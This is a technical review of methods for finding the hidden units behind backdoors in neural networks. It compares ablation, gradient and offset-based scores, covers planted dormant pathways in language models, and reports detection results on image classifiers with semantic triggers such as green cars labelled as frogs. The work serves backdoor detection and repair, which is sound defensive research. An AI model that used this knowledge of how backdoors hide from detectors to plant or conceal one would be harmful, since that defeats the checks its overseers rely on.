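| Fraction of the original | Does a weaker signal lower the score? | Necessity | Only with triggered inputs |
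| Value from a clean input, in a triggered run | Does the backdoor need the trigger's effect on this unit? | Necessity | Yes, but requires triggered inputs |
| Value from a triggered input, in a clean run | Is the trigger's effect on this unit enough? | Sufficiency, given the other units | Yes, but requires triggered inputs |
| Samples from a range | How does the score vary with the activation? | Depends on the values | Only if the range extends above zero |
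| Original plus an offset | Can more activation change the score? | Potential influence | Yes |

The offset is the only intervention in the table that reliably tests silent units without triggered inputs. However, it shows only that a unit could change the class score if something activated it, which is true of both the frog-eyes unit and the green one. Some offsets may be large enough to flip the prediction, which would show that the unit is sufficient at that value, but not whether the trigger ever produces that value.

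### Activations that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that the unnatural combinations Bleher warned of can arise even when every value comes from a real input. Suppose the activations of two units fill a disc of radius $r$. One image gives the point $(r, 0)$, measured from the centre, and another gives $(0, r)$. Copying the first unit's value into the second image's run gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Enough copying also produces points outside any other shape, except a box aligned with the axes.

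Leaving the natural range is often harmless. If the next layer is insensitive to the direction of the change, its output stays the same. Leaving the range does damage when the intervention activates a hidden pathway, a normally inactive part of the network that can affect the output. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units in which a positive total means class A. They take two class-B examples and add the average difference between the classes to each. Both become class A, as an experimenter would expect. The output alone doesn't show that one changed entirely because of a unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class, while the other changed because of a unit that class A normally uses.

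One common response is resampling, which replaces an activation with its value on another input. Each value is then realistic, but the disc example shows that the combination may still not be. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces a component's output with the constant $a^*$ that keeps the model's loss as low as possible. A random replacement $A$ that doesn't depend on the input can't do better on average, because

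$$\mathbb{E}_A \big[ L(A) \big] \geq \min_a L(a) = L(a^*) ,$$

where $L(a)$ is the average loss when the component always outputs $a$. The paper attributes any extra loss to "spoofing": the replacement misleads the rest of the network as well as withholding information. Optimal constants therefore give a better estimate of how much the network needs a component. They don't help much with silent units, since a constant fitted to clean inputs has little reason to move far from zero.

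Researchers can also flag interventions that push activations too far from normal. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that grade other models' answers, measures this with a distance that accounts for how activations usually vary together. It classifies a distant activation as harmful if the intervention also changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference.

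The evidence for this approach is poor. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, they tested whether distance could identify those that worked only through a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the nearest normal activation scored between 0.20 and 0.62. The type of distance that *reward-lens* uses scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway. In the pronoun task, the interventions that relied on planted pathways were closer to normal activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small change in activations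 alter the decision.

Liu and Chen got better results by looking at the later layers. They restricted each later unit to its normal range for the same answer, then measured how much of the decision remained. This scored at least 0.82 on average when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their normal ranges. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal ranges. That is reassuring about individual units but not about combinations, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual.

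Searching for the best intervention makes the problem worse. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already shown that patching a direction in activation space can succeed through a normally dormant pathway. Liu and Chen trained a method to find such directions, and in the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly from planted pathways that pushed individual units out of range. Testing fixed units one by one avoids this kind of search, although picking the top scorers from thousands of units is a mild form of it.

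A backdoor is a pathway that clean inputs leave inactive, so a defender looking for one wants to activate it. A filter that rejects any state unlike those of clean inputs could therefore reject the backdoor too. However, an offset may also activate pathways that no input uses, and the defender can't use clean images to tell these pathways from a backdoor.

The objection matters least in the last hidden layer. No units come between this layer and the class scores, so an unusual combination of activations can't activate anything new, and only the size of the offset may be unrealistic. The objection also matters less when the defender plans to delete the unit, because the edited network will run with that activation at zero. Liu and Chen note that unusual states may be acceptable when the claim is only that a component is sufficient to control a behaviour.

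### What interventions cost

With $n$ units, $m$ inputs and $k$ values per unit, testing each unit separately takes $(kn + 1)m$ forward passes. SODA uses one value per unit, so it takes as many passes as leave-one-out. With 20 values per unit, the earlier example of 512 units and 2,500 images would take 25.6 million passes. Activation patching needs an extra pass for each input that supplies values.

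Optimal constants take more compute to find. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each constant at the component's average and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, with 20 examples per step. For 512 units, this would take up to 10.2 million forward passes and as many backward passes before any effects are measured.

*Neural Network Attributions* reduces the cost by approximating the average outcome from the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the inputs:

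$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{do}(x_i = v)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2} \text{Tr}\big( \nabla^2 f(\mu) \, \Sigma \big) .$$

$\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are taken under the intervention, which fixes input $i$ at $v$. A shortcut for the second term reduced the time per calculation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds on a handwritten-digit network. But the formula assumes smooth activation functions. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives, and therefore the second term, are zero almost everywhere. The formula then gives only the output for a single average input, which may be a poor estimate of the average output.

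The choice of layer affects the running time far more than these refinements do. Sun and colleagues applied SODA to different layers of one 18-layer image classifier. The last layer took 51 seconds and a deep layer 96 seconds, but a middle layer took 2.3 hours and a shallow one 9.7 hours. Earlier layers in such networks have many more units, and more of the network has to run again after each change to one of them.

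The computing time CARE needs to find the responsible units grows only in proportion to the number of units. In Sun and colleagues' backdoor experiment on traffic signs, finding the units took 80 of the 493 seconds, and most of the remaining time went to adjusting their weights. Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, list computational demands as an open problem and warn that the complexity of causal models grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is true of methods that search over combinations of variables.

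Causal analysis is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Much of the difficulty comes from deciding which variables to change together and which to hold fixed. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, so testing every pair takes about 256 times as long as testing every unit, and there are $2^{512}$ possible groups of any size. CARE and SODA avoid this search by changing one unit at a time and letting the rest of the network respond normally. However, this approach misses units that compensate for each other.

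## When do the two kinds of score rank units alike, and when do they differ?

Whether leave-one-out, gradients and offsets rank hidden units alike depends on how active the units are on the chosen inputs and whether the class score changes linearly with a unit's activation. The class score always changes linearly with activations in the last hidden layer, so that layer is the easiest place to see how activity alone can affect a ranking.

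### The last hidden layer

Let $w_i$ be unit $i$'s weight to the target class and $\bar h_i$ its mean activation over the clean inputs. In this layer the class score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and SODA takes the absolute value of the change, so the three scores are

$$\text{leave-one-out} = w_i \bar h_i , \qquad \text{gradient} = w_i , \qquad \text{offset of 1} = |w_i| .$$

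Shapley values, SubSample and activation times gradient all equal leave-one-out here, because the units' contributions add up. Dhamdhere and colleagues work out that conductance equals $w_i (h_i(x) - h_i(x'))$ for an image $x$ and a baseline $x'$. This matches leave-one-out on that image if the unit has zero activation on the baseline.

The scores therefore reduce to two kinds, the weight times the activation and the weight alone. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Over ten years, each dollar in the first grows to $1.05 and each dollar in the second grows to $10. Someone puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The first then accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000, but an extra dollar would have earned far more in the second.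 Leave-one-out measures how much each investment contributed to the total, while gradients and offsets measure how much an extra dollar in each would add.

When do the two orders match? Take two units with positive weights, where unit 1 has the larger weight. Leave-one-out reverses their order exactly when

$$\frac{\bar h_2}{\bar h_1} > \frac{w_1}{w_2} ,$$

that is, when unit 2 is more active than unit 1 by a larger factor than the one by which its weight is smaller. If all the units are about equally active, the rankings mostly agree. They disagree most about units that are nearly silent on clean inputs, which are the units a backdoor is likely to use.

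In this layer, scaling each unit's offset to its typical activation to reconcile the scores just reproduces leave-one-out, because an offset of $\bar h_i$ changes the class score by $w_i \bar h_i$. The scaling therefore removes the only advantage of a fixed offset.

### A three-unit example

Suppose units A, B and C feed the target class as follows.

| Unit | Weight | Clean mean | Triggered mean | Leave-one-out, clean | Offset of 1 | Leave-one-out, triggered | Effect of the trigger |
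|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 8.0 | +7.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| C | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from resetting each unit's activation on triggered inputs to its clean mean. Resetting A lowers the class score by $2.0 \times (4.0 - 0.1) = 7.8$, which is how much the trigger had raised it through A. The trigger had lowered the score by 1.4 through B and did not change it through C. The three effects add up to the total change of 6.4 because the layer is linear.

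A is the responsible unit, but neither clean-input score ranks it first. Leave-one-out ranks B first because B is active on ordinary images, and it gives A less than a seventh of B's score. The offset ranks C first because C has the largest weight, even though the trigger never activates it. Both scores place A second of the three units, but a real layer may have hundreds of units like B and C, which could push A far down both rankings.

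Leave-one-out finds A easily when it is run on triggered inputs. In this layer, the offset score is the same on every input, so triggered images don't improve it, and a defender who has only clean images can compute it just as well.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends removing active units, injecting high activations into inactive ones, and keeping as candidates all units that pass either test. On the clean inputs here, this would keep all three units at any sensible threshold. The defender would no longer miss A but would have no reason to prefer it to the other two.

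### Where the class score bends

In earlier layers the class score need not be a straight-line function of a unit's activation. Fix one image, and let $f(t)$ be the class score under do($h = t$). The three scores before averaging, and without SODA's absolute value, are then

$$f(h) - f(0) = \int_0^h f'(t)\, dt , \qquad f'(h) , \qquad f(h+1) - f(h) = \int_h^{h+1} f'(t)\, dt .$$

The leave-one-out score is the activation times the average slope between zero and the current activation, as Ancona and colleagues point out for input features. The gradient is the slope at the current activation, and the offset score is the average slope just above it. These slopes are equal on a straight line, but on a bent one they can differ so much that one score is zero and another is large.

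| Class score as a function of $t$ | Current activation | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Offset of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped: $\min(t, 1)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low threshold: $\max(0, t - 0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| High threshold: $\max(0, t - 2)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the capped unit from the discussion of gradients. It is a case of saturation, and the offset does no better there than the gradient. ReLU networks can produce such caps because $\min(t, 1) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - t)$, where the $\max$ term is a unit in the next layer that outputs zero once $t$ reaches 1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same problem in language models and the same remedy, averaging the gradient along a path.

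Attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word draws on the others, is another source of saturation in language models. It passes scores through a softmax, which is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, that is about 6.9, far outside the range where the local slope is accurate.

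In the two threshold rows, the unit feeds a rectified unit that is off. An offset of 1 crosses the low threshold but not the high one. If the trigger pushed the unit in the last row to 4, the class score would rise by 2, an effect that none of the three clean-input scores detects. A larger offset would reveal this effect, but the activation would be less natural.

Both scores also depend on whether they are computed before or after a unit's own ReLU. Suppose the unit computes $\max(0, z)$ and $z$ is −3. Adding 1 to $z$ leaves the unit off, and the gradient with respect to $z$ is zero. Adding 1 to the output changes what later layers receive, and the gradient with respect to the output can be large. In the three-unit example, the gradient with respect to the output of the silent unit C is 2.5.

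### Units that replace or need each other

The two green units in the toy classifier were redundant only for its predictions. Removing either unit still lowered the "frog" score by 3, so leave-one-out on the class score would have found both. Redundancy is harder to detect when the class score itself levels off.

Suppose units P and Q each have an activation of 4 on a triggered image and 0 on a clean one, and the next layer adds $\min(P + Q, 4)$ to the class score. Either unit alone is enough to add the full 4. In a second network, the next layer instead adds $\max(0, P + Q - 4)$, so both units are needed on triggered images.

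| Score for P | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, triggered image | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient, triggered image | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, triggered image | 2 | 2 |
| Removing P and Q together, triggered image | 4 | 4 |
| Offset of 1, clean image | 1 | 0 |

If either unit is enough to produce the target-class prediction, leave-one-out fails even with triggered images, because Q still produces the prediction when P is removed. The offset succeeds on clean images, where both units are inactive and neither can mask the other's effect. If both units are needed, leave-one-out succeeds on triggered images and the offset fails on clean ones. This is a strong reason to follow Mueller's advice to use both interventions, despite the extra false alarms.

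The Shapley value gives P a score of 2 in both networks. It divides the credit fairly, but a defender cannot use it to determine whether disabling P alone would remove the backdoor. Leave-one-out scores do show this, although in the second network they add up to 8 for a total effect of 4. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) traces many such disagreements to differences in how the methods share out effects that depend on several variables at once.

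Sun and colleagues suggest that "green" and "wheels" jointly produce "frog", which would mean that both are needed. An offset on the green unit can then have an effect on a clean picture of a car, where the wheels unit is already active, but may have none on a picture of a bird, where the wheels unit is inactive. Scoring each true class separately, as Sun and colleagues do, therefore helps in earlier layers but not in the last hidden layer, where they run SODA by default.

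Mueller cites evidence that trained networks contain many units with similar functions, but concedes that nobody had yet shown full redundancy in a large language model, meaning a group of components in which some would have the same effect as all of them together. When several components push the output in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

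Researchers have documented a related case, preemption, in which a backup component takes over only after another has failed. Leave-one-out misses the backup, and it finds the first component only if the backup compensates partially rather than fully. Removing the components already found and retesting the rest can expose the backup, but only if the first component is among those found.

Redundancy also means that adding up single-unit scores doesn't reliably predict what an edit will do. Ancona and colleagues proved that for the methods they studied, including leave-one-out and activation times gradient, the scores of every group add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly. They measured the discrepancy by removing random sets of features from the inputs to image and text classifiers. Leave-one-out was the best predictor for the smallest sets and got steadily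 worse as the sets grew. Gradients averaged along a path did better for large sets. On one shallow text classifier that behaved almost linearly, all the methods gave nearly the same results.

### Effects that cancel

A unit can raise the class score along one path through the network and lower it along another. Mueller illustrates this by retelling a philosopher's example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker survived by ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but the boulder did not save the hiker, who would have survived without it. The boulder's direct effect on survival was negative, while its indirect effect, through the ducking, was positive.

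Leave-one-out measures the total effect, which matters if the defender deletes the unit and changes nothing else. When the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in a gradient estimate of either one can be a large error relative to the total. Suppose removing a unit has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the correct value.

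Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found such cases in the Pythia language models. Among the three worst underestimates they highlight, two neurons had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects. To fix this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one extra backward pass per layer. Unlike SODA, their method also takes absolute values on each input before averaging over inputs, so a unit with opposite effects on two inputs doesn't score zero.

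### How closely gradients track real interventions

Attribution patching estimates the effect of changing an activation from $h$ to $h'$ by multiplying the change by the gradient:

$$f(h') - f(h) \approx (h' - h)\, f'(h) .$$

The estimate is activation times gradient with the sign reversed when $h' = 0$, and the gradient itself when $h' = h + 1$. Tests of attribution patching therefore indicate how well gradients approximate the effects of both leave-one-out and offsets, although most use language models and copy $h'$ from a second input.

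Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, explain that a substitute for real interventions is useful because each intervention takes its own forward pass. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of all of them. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the alternatives that did not use gradients.

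Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to choose which components to test with real interventions. Those tests expose units whose effects the gradient overestimated, but they can miss a unit whose effect was underestimated, because it may never be chosen for testing. To bound this risk, the researchers intervene on random subsets of the remaining units, much as SubSample does. If the units don't interact, this gives an unbiased estimate of a single unit's effect.

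Later tests found large errors in some estimates. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.006 between attribution patching's estimates and the measured effects of intervening on the outputs of whole feedforward layers in GPT-2 Large. Replacing the gradients with a different set of backward rules raised the correlation to 0.956. Changing a whole layer's output is a much larger intervention than changing one neuron, so we can infer little about single units from this result.

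In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. The rankings were somewhat more accurate, with a Kendall correlation between 0.35 and 0.72 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In one task on GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 most important attention heads, but it ranked the remaining one 27th, while real intervention ranked it seventh.

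Zhang and Wang explain the errors with the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a change of size $\delta$,

$$f(h + \delta) - f(h) = \delta f'(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} \delta^2 f''(h) + \dots$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor expansion, so doubling the change doubles the estimate but roughly quadruples the error. The curvature $f''$ comes mostly from the rest of the network, and its correlation with the curvature of the unit's own activation function was only 0.04. Adding the second term cut the error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neurons measured before their activation function. For neurons measured after it, the error fell by only 2% to 7%, which Zhang and Wang attribute to an almost linear response.

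That last figure is encouraging for scoring hidden units with gradients, because the activations in this comparison are of the same kind. The correction itself would help little in a ReLU image classifier, because $f$ is piecewise linear. Its second derivative $f''$ is zero almost everywhere, and the errors come from units that switch on or off between $h$ and $h + \delta$. Gradients taken at several points between the two can detect those switches. Even in smooth networks, a single correction can overshoot. On one task with a Pythia model, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and splitting the change into five steps lowered it to 18%.

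Taking the gradient halfway between $h$ and $h'$ also removes the second-order error in a smooth network, because the errors from curvature on the two sides of the midpoint cancel. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that such estimates were close to the true effect at the point where the model's answer is read off.

A few real interventions can also show how wrong the other estimates are. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors on a single prompt tend to share one sign. They measured the exact effects of 256 neurons per layer, used some of those measurements as a representative sample, and added the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. In a model with 9 billion parameters, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The correction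 helps more with the size of effects than with their ranking, because adding the same number to every unchecked estimate doesn't change their signed order.

Influence estimates tend to be wrong for the same components, and in the same way, across prompts. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Corrections learned separately for each attention head reduced the error in estimated average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%, and such corrections can change the ranking. A defender could similarly learn each unit's error from one set of clean images and use it to correct the estimates on another. This would not help with a unit whose behaviour changes only when the trigger appears.

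The weakest recent agreement was in π0.5, a robot-control model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the correlation between attribution patching and real interventions on the model's layers was 0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance. For changes to the directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect than for any other change, but the real effect was negative. The paper warns that gradients that work for one architecture may not work for another.

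For image classifiers, the most relevant figure is still the 0.92 correlation that Dhamdhere and colleagues found between activation times gradient and the effect of removing a filter. Gradients look good enough to shortlist single units in these classifiers, especially in late layers, but they are less reliable for choosing between units with similar scores or for ruling a unit out.

### Are gradients merely correlational?

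Sun and colleagues (2022), in their paper on CARE, reject gradients for choosing which units to repair. They argue that gradient-based methods draw on "statistical correlations", whereas repair requires finding the units that cause the defect. If that were right, we could choose between the two kinds of score without running an experiment.

But a gradient is itself the result of an intervention, a very small one:

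$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h} = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{y_c(x \mid \text{do}(h = h(x) + \epsilon)) - y_c(x)}{\epsilon} .$$

It requires only one image, whereas a correlation requires several images on which the activation varies. Kramár and colleagues accordingly use the do-operator to define the quantity that attribution patching approximates. Leave-one-out is also an intervention, do($h = 0$), although Sun and colleagues contrasted it with their causal analysis in 2024.

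A truly correlational score would be high for the unit that responds to green paint but has no weight to "frog", because the unit's activation would rise and fall with the "frog" score over a mixture of clean and triggered images. The unit's gradient, leave-one-out score and offset score would all be zero, so on this test the gradient agrees with the interventions rather than with the correlation.

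In the last hidden layer, SODA's score with an offset of 1 equals the absolute value of the gradient, so it makes no sense to call one causal and the other correlational.

The objection to gradients partly holds in earlier layers, but for a different reason. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, while a repair or a trigger makes a large one. If the class score changes nonlinearly over that range, the gradient can miss a responsible unit or give its effect the wrong sign, as in π0.5. A larger intervention can expose this approximation error and sometimes correct it.

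The disagreement between leave-one-out and offsets has no such remedy, because both can be exact and still rank the units differently. They make different changes, and may make them on inputs where the responsible units are inactive. Sun and colleagues attribute leave-one-out's weaker results in backdoor detection to this inactivity on clean inputs, which is unrelated to correlation. Even an exact causal effect doesn't guarantee that a unit is responsible. For example, raising unit C by 1 would add 2.5 to the class score, but C isn't responsible for the trigger's effect because the trigger never raises it.

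## What did the direct comparison on backdoored image classifiers find?

Sun and colleagues compared SODA's offset with influence estimates in two experiments. In the first, they checked how well each method identifies the hidden units that become active when the trigger appears. In the second, they used the scores to decide whether a model has a backdoor. The offset did much better in both, but the design of the first experiment favoured it. When another group later tested SODA on a different kind of backdoor, it did little better than guessing on ordinary classifiers.

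Both experiments used fourteen classifiers with a semantic backdoor and seven clean ones, trained on six image datasets with 10 to 101 classes. Besides the green cars, the triggers included striped T-shirts labelled as pullovers, left-turn signs on a dark background labelled as 20 km/h limits, and kangaroos on grass labelled as faces. In each backdoored model, the triggered images all came from one class, the victim class. Attack success rates ranged from 83% to 100%.

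### Guilty and benign units

For the unit-level experiment, Sun and colleagues used triggered images, which a defender would not have. They measured every unit's activation on triggered images and on clean images, and noted which units stood out in each set. They called a unit "guilty" if it stood out only on triggered images and "benign" if it stood out only on clean ones.

To decide what stands out, they used the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median. A value $x_i$ gets the anomaly index

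$$\frac{|x_i - \text{median}(x)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} ,$$

and counts as an outlier if the index is above 2. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. Medians are useful here because a few extreme units barely affect them, whereas they would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and so hide themselves. Sun and colleagues say that a value with an index above 2 has a 95% chance of being an outlier. It would be more accurate to say that about 5% of perfectly ordinary values exceed 2.

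They then scored each unit's effect on the target class using only clean images, applied the same rule to the scores, and counted how many guilty and benign units it selected. The percentages are averages over the 14 backdoored models.

| Score | Guilty units selected | Benign units selected |
|---|---|---|
| SODA's offset | 90.3% | 26.7% |
| Influence estimation | 63.2% | 76.4% |

Influence estimation selected a larger share of the benign units than of the guilty ones. By these labels, it did worse than random selection, which would on average select equal shares of both.

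### What the labels reward

Both labels depend only on activation, so a unit with no effect on the target class, like the green-paint unit, can be labeled guilty. A good measure of causal effect would give such a unit a score of zero, which would be counted as a miss. Some of the 9.7% of guilty units that the offset did not select may therefore have been correct rejections.

The benign label is a bigger problem for the comparison, because the labels largely determined this part of the result in advance. Benign units are defined as those that are unusually active on clean images. In the last hidden layer, leave-one-out scores rise with that activity, so benign units score highly unless their weights are small. Guilty units aren't unusually active on clean images, so they score highly only if their weights are large.

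The labels also don't capture the offset's typical mistake, which is selecting inactive units with large weights. In the earlier three-unit example, A would be labelled guilty, B, which is active mainly on clean images, would be labelled benign, and C, which is never active, would get neither label. The offset ranks C first, but selecting C would not change either percentage. The experiment does penalise leave-one-out's mistake, which is selecting units that are active on clean images.

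Sun and colleagues don't report how many units each method selected in total, so we can't tell what share of the selected units were guilty. The missing totals also make the 26.7% hard to interpret. If the offset selected about a quarter of all units, it selected benign units at the same rate as any others.

Units that stand out on both triggered and clean images are in neither category, although a unit that serves both the backdoor and correct predictions is the hardest kind to repair. The triggered images also all show green cars, while the description of the experiment doesn't say which classes the clean images come from. If they come from all classes, a unit that responds to wheels could stand out on the triggered images but not on the clean ones, and would count as guilty just because every triggered image shows a car. Comparing green cars with other cars would avoid this.

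The researchers had triggered images, so they could have run a fairer test. On those images, they could have reset each unit to its average activation on clean images, measured how far the target class score fell, and checked which method's clean-image scores best predicted the drop. A method would then lose credit for ranking a unit like C first.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that, in these 14 models, most of the units that stood out only with the trigger also had an unusually large potential effect on the target class. An offset could reveal this effect using clean images alone. This result was not guaranteed, because a network could in principle spread a backdoor over many units that each have a small effect on the target class.

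### From unit scores to a verdict

To detect a backdoor, SODA looks for a class whose pattern of unit scores differs from the patterns of the other classes. Let $s_{j,c}$ be the list of all the units' scores for predicted class $c$, computed on clean images of class $j$. SODA calculates the correlation

$$r_{j,c} = \text{corr}\Big( s_{j,c}, \; \underset{c' \neq c}{\text{average}} \; s_{j,c'} \Big)$$

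and averages it over all the source classes $j$. Sun and colleagues treat an abnormally low average as a sign that $c$ is the target class of a backdoor. If no class has one, SODA declares the model clean.

The running example is a classifier of coloured digits that labels an 8 on a blue background as a 3. The average correlation is 0.45 for class 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine classes. The median is 0.68 and the MAD is 0.035, which gives class 3 an anomaly index of 4.4. Class 8, the victim, has the next highest index, 1.5, which is well below the threshold.

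SODA then looks for the victim class by running clean images of every other class through the classifier and comparing their average scores for the target. The idea is that the victim's ordinary features also raise the target's score. If the backdoor makes the classifier label blue 8s as 3s, for example, the shape of an 8 probably adds to the score for 3. Classes that look alike also tend to raise each other's scores, so SODA discards pairs where the effect runs both ways.

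In the example, clean 8s had the highest average score for class 3, at 1.67, followed by 5s at 1.08. But the formula above gives the 8s an anomaly index of only 1.6, so SODA must have used a looser criterion at this step. The step doesn't use unit scores, so when Sun and colleagues replaced the offset with leave-one-out or SubSample, the change could only affect whether SODA found a target class, and which one.

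### Results on 21 models

Sun and colleagues also ran three existing backdoor detectors. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm search for a small pattern that makes the model assign images to a given class, and they flag the model if the pattern is unusually small. EX-RAY returns a probability that the model has a backdoor, so it is not in the table.

| Method | Named the right classes | Named a wrong class | Missed the backdoor | Flagged a clean model |
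|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 14 of 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 7 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 of 14 | 1 | 10 | 1 of 7 |
| SubSample | 3 of 14 | 1 | 10 | 1 of 7 |
| K-Arm | 0 of 14 | 7 | 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 14 | 1 | 13 | 3 of 7 |

EX-RAY gave nine of the 14 backdoored models more than a 60% probability of being backdoored, and gave the other five and all the clean models less than 50%. It doesn't name the classes, but it was better than leave-one-out at detecting whether a model was backdoored.

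Leave-one-out identified three backdoors: the green cars, one of the two traffic-sign backdoors and the striped T-shirts. It found the green-car backdoor in an 18-layer network but missed it in a 50-layer network trained on the same data.

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between SODA and leave-one-out. SODA was right about 11 backdoored models that leave-one-out got wrong, and the reverse never happened. There is less evidence about false alarms. Sun and colleagues trained four more clean digit classifiers, and SODA cleared them all. In three of these, one class had only 30%, 10% and 1% as many training images as each of the others, respectively. That makes 11 clean models without a false alarm, but a detector that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still clear all 11 about 9% of the time.

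SODA flagged no classes in the seven clean models in the main test, which is surprising given the stated threshold. Those models have 213 classes in total. If their correlations followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them, or about five classes, would be low enough to count as outliers. Either clean models rarely have such extreme correlations, or the experiments used stricter thresholds than the one in the paper.

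### Why leave-one-out missed so many

Sun and colleagues say leave-one-out failed because the responsible units are inactive on clean images. It may also have failed for another reason, if the units they analysed feed directly into the class scores.

The paper identifies the analysed layer only as the "last dense layer". In networks like the 18-layer one, the only dense layer is the one that computes the class scores, so the units are probably its inputs, which affect the scores linearly. They can't be its outputs, although one example in the paper, which describes ten such units in a ten-class network, could be read that way. Adding 1 to a class score changes only that score, so every class would have the same correlation of −1 and none could stand out.

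The results also fit a linear layer, in which Leave-one-out and SubSample give the same scores. The two methods reached the same verdict on all 21 models. That agreement alone would be weak evidence, because most of the verdicts were "clean". But both methods also flagged the same clean digit classifier and named the same two wrong classes for it. On a sign-language classifier that labels a poorly lit Z as an L, both wrongly named H and N. These shared errors would be unlikely if the layer were not linear.

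If the layer is linear, SODA's scores are the sizes of the weights, so the search for the target class compares weights across classes. Averaging over the source classes changes nothing because every source class gives the same scores.

Leave-one-out multiplies each weight by the unit's average clean activation. Because this average is the same for every class, it makes the classes' score patterns look alike, as an example with three made-up units shows.

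| Unit | Clean activation | Weight to target | Average weight to other classes | Leave-one-out, target | Leave-one-out, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4 | 12 |
| Second | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The target class's weights have a correlation of −0.99 with the average weights of the other classes, so the target would stand out sharply by its weights. But its leave-one-out scores have a correlation of 0.99 with those of the other classes, so SODA's procedure would detect nothing unusual. The scores are so similar because the first unit is by far the most active and dominates both columns.

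So leave-one-out may have failed partly because it doesn't suit a detector that compares classes by correlation. For most units, dividing the leave-one-out score by the clean activation still recovers the weight. This fails only for units that are completely inactive on the clean images. A detector designed for leave-one-out could have done this division before comparing the classes.

In a linear layer, the absolute gradient equals SODA's score, so it would have produced the same target classes, including all 14 correct ones. Gradients are influence estimates, but Sun and colleagues didn't include them in the comparison. Their results are strong evidence that weights are more useful than weights times clean activations for this kind of detector, but they are not evidence that interventions beat influence estimates in general.

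### Earlier layers

Earlier layers would test the difference better, because an offset and a gradient can give different results there. Sun and colleagues ran SODA on four layers of three 18-layer classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One labels green cars as frogs, one labels cars in front of a striped wall as trucks, and one has no backdoor.

| Layer | Green cars | Striped wall | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
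| Last | Found | Found | Cleared |
| Deep | Found | Found | Cleared |
| Middle | Found | Missed | Cleared |
| Shallow | Missed | Missed | Cleared |

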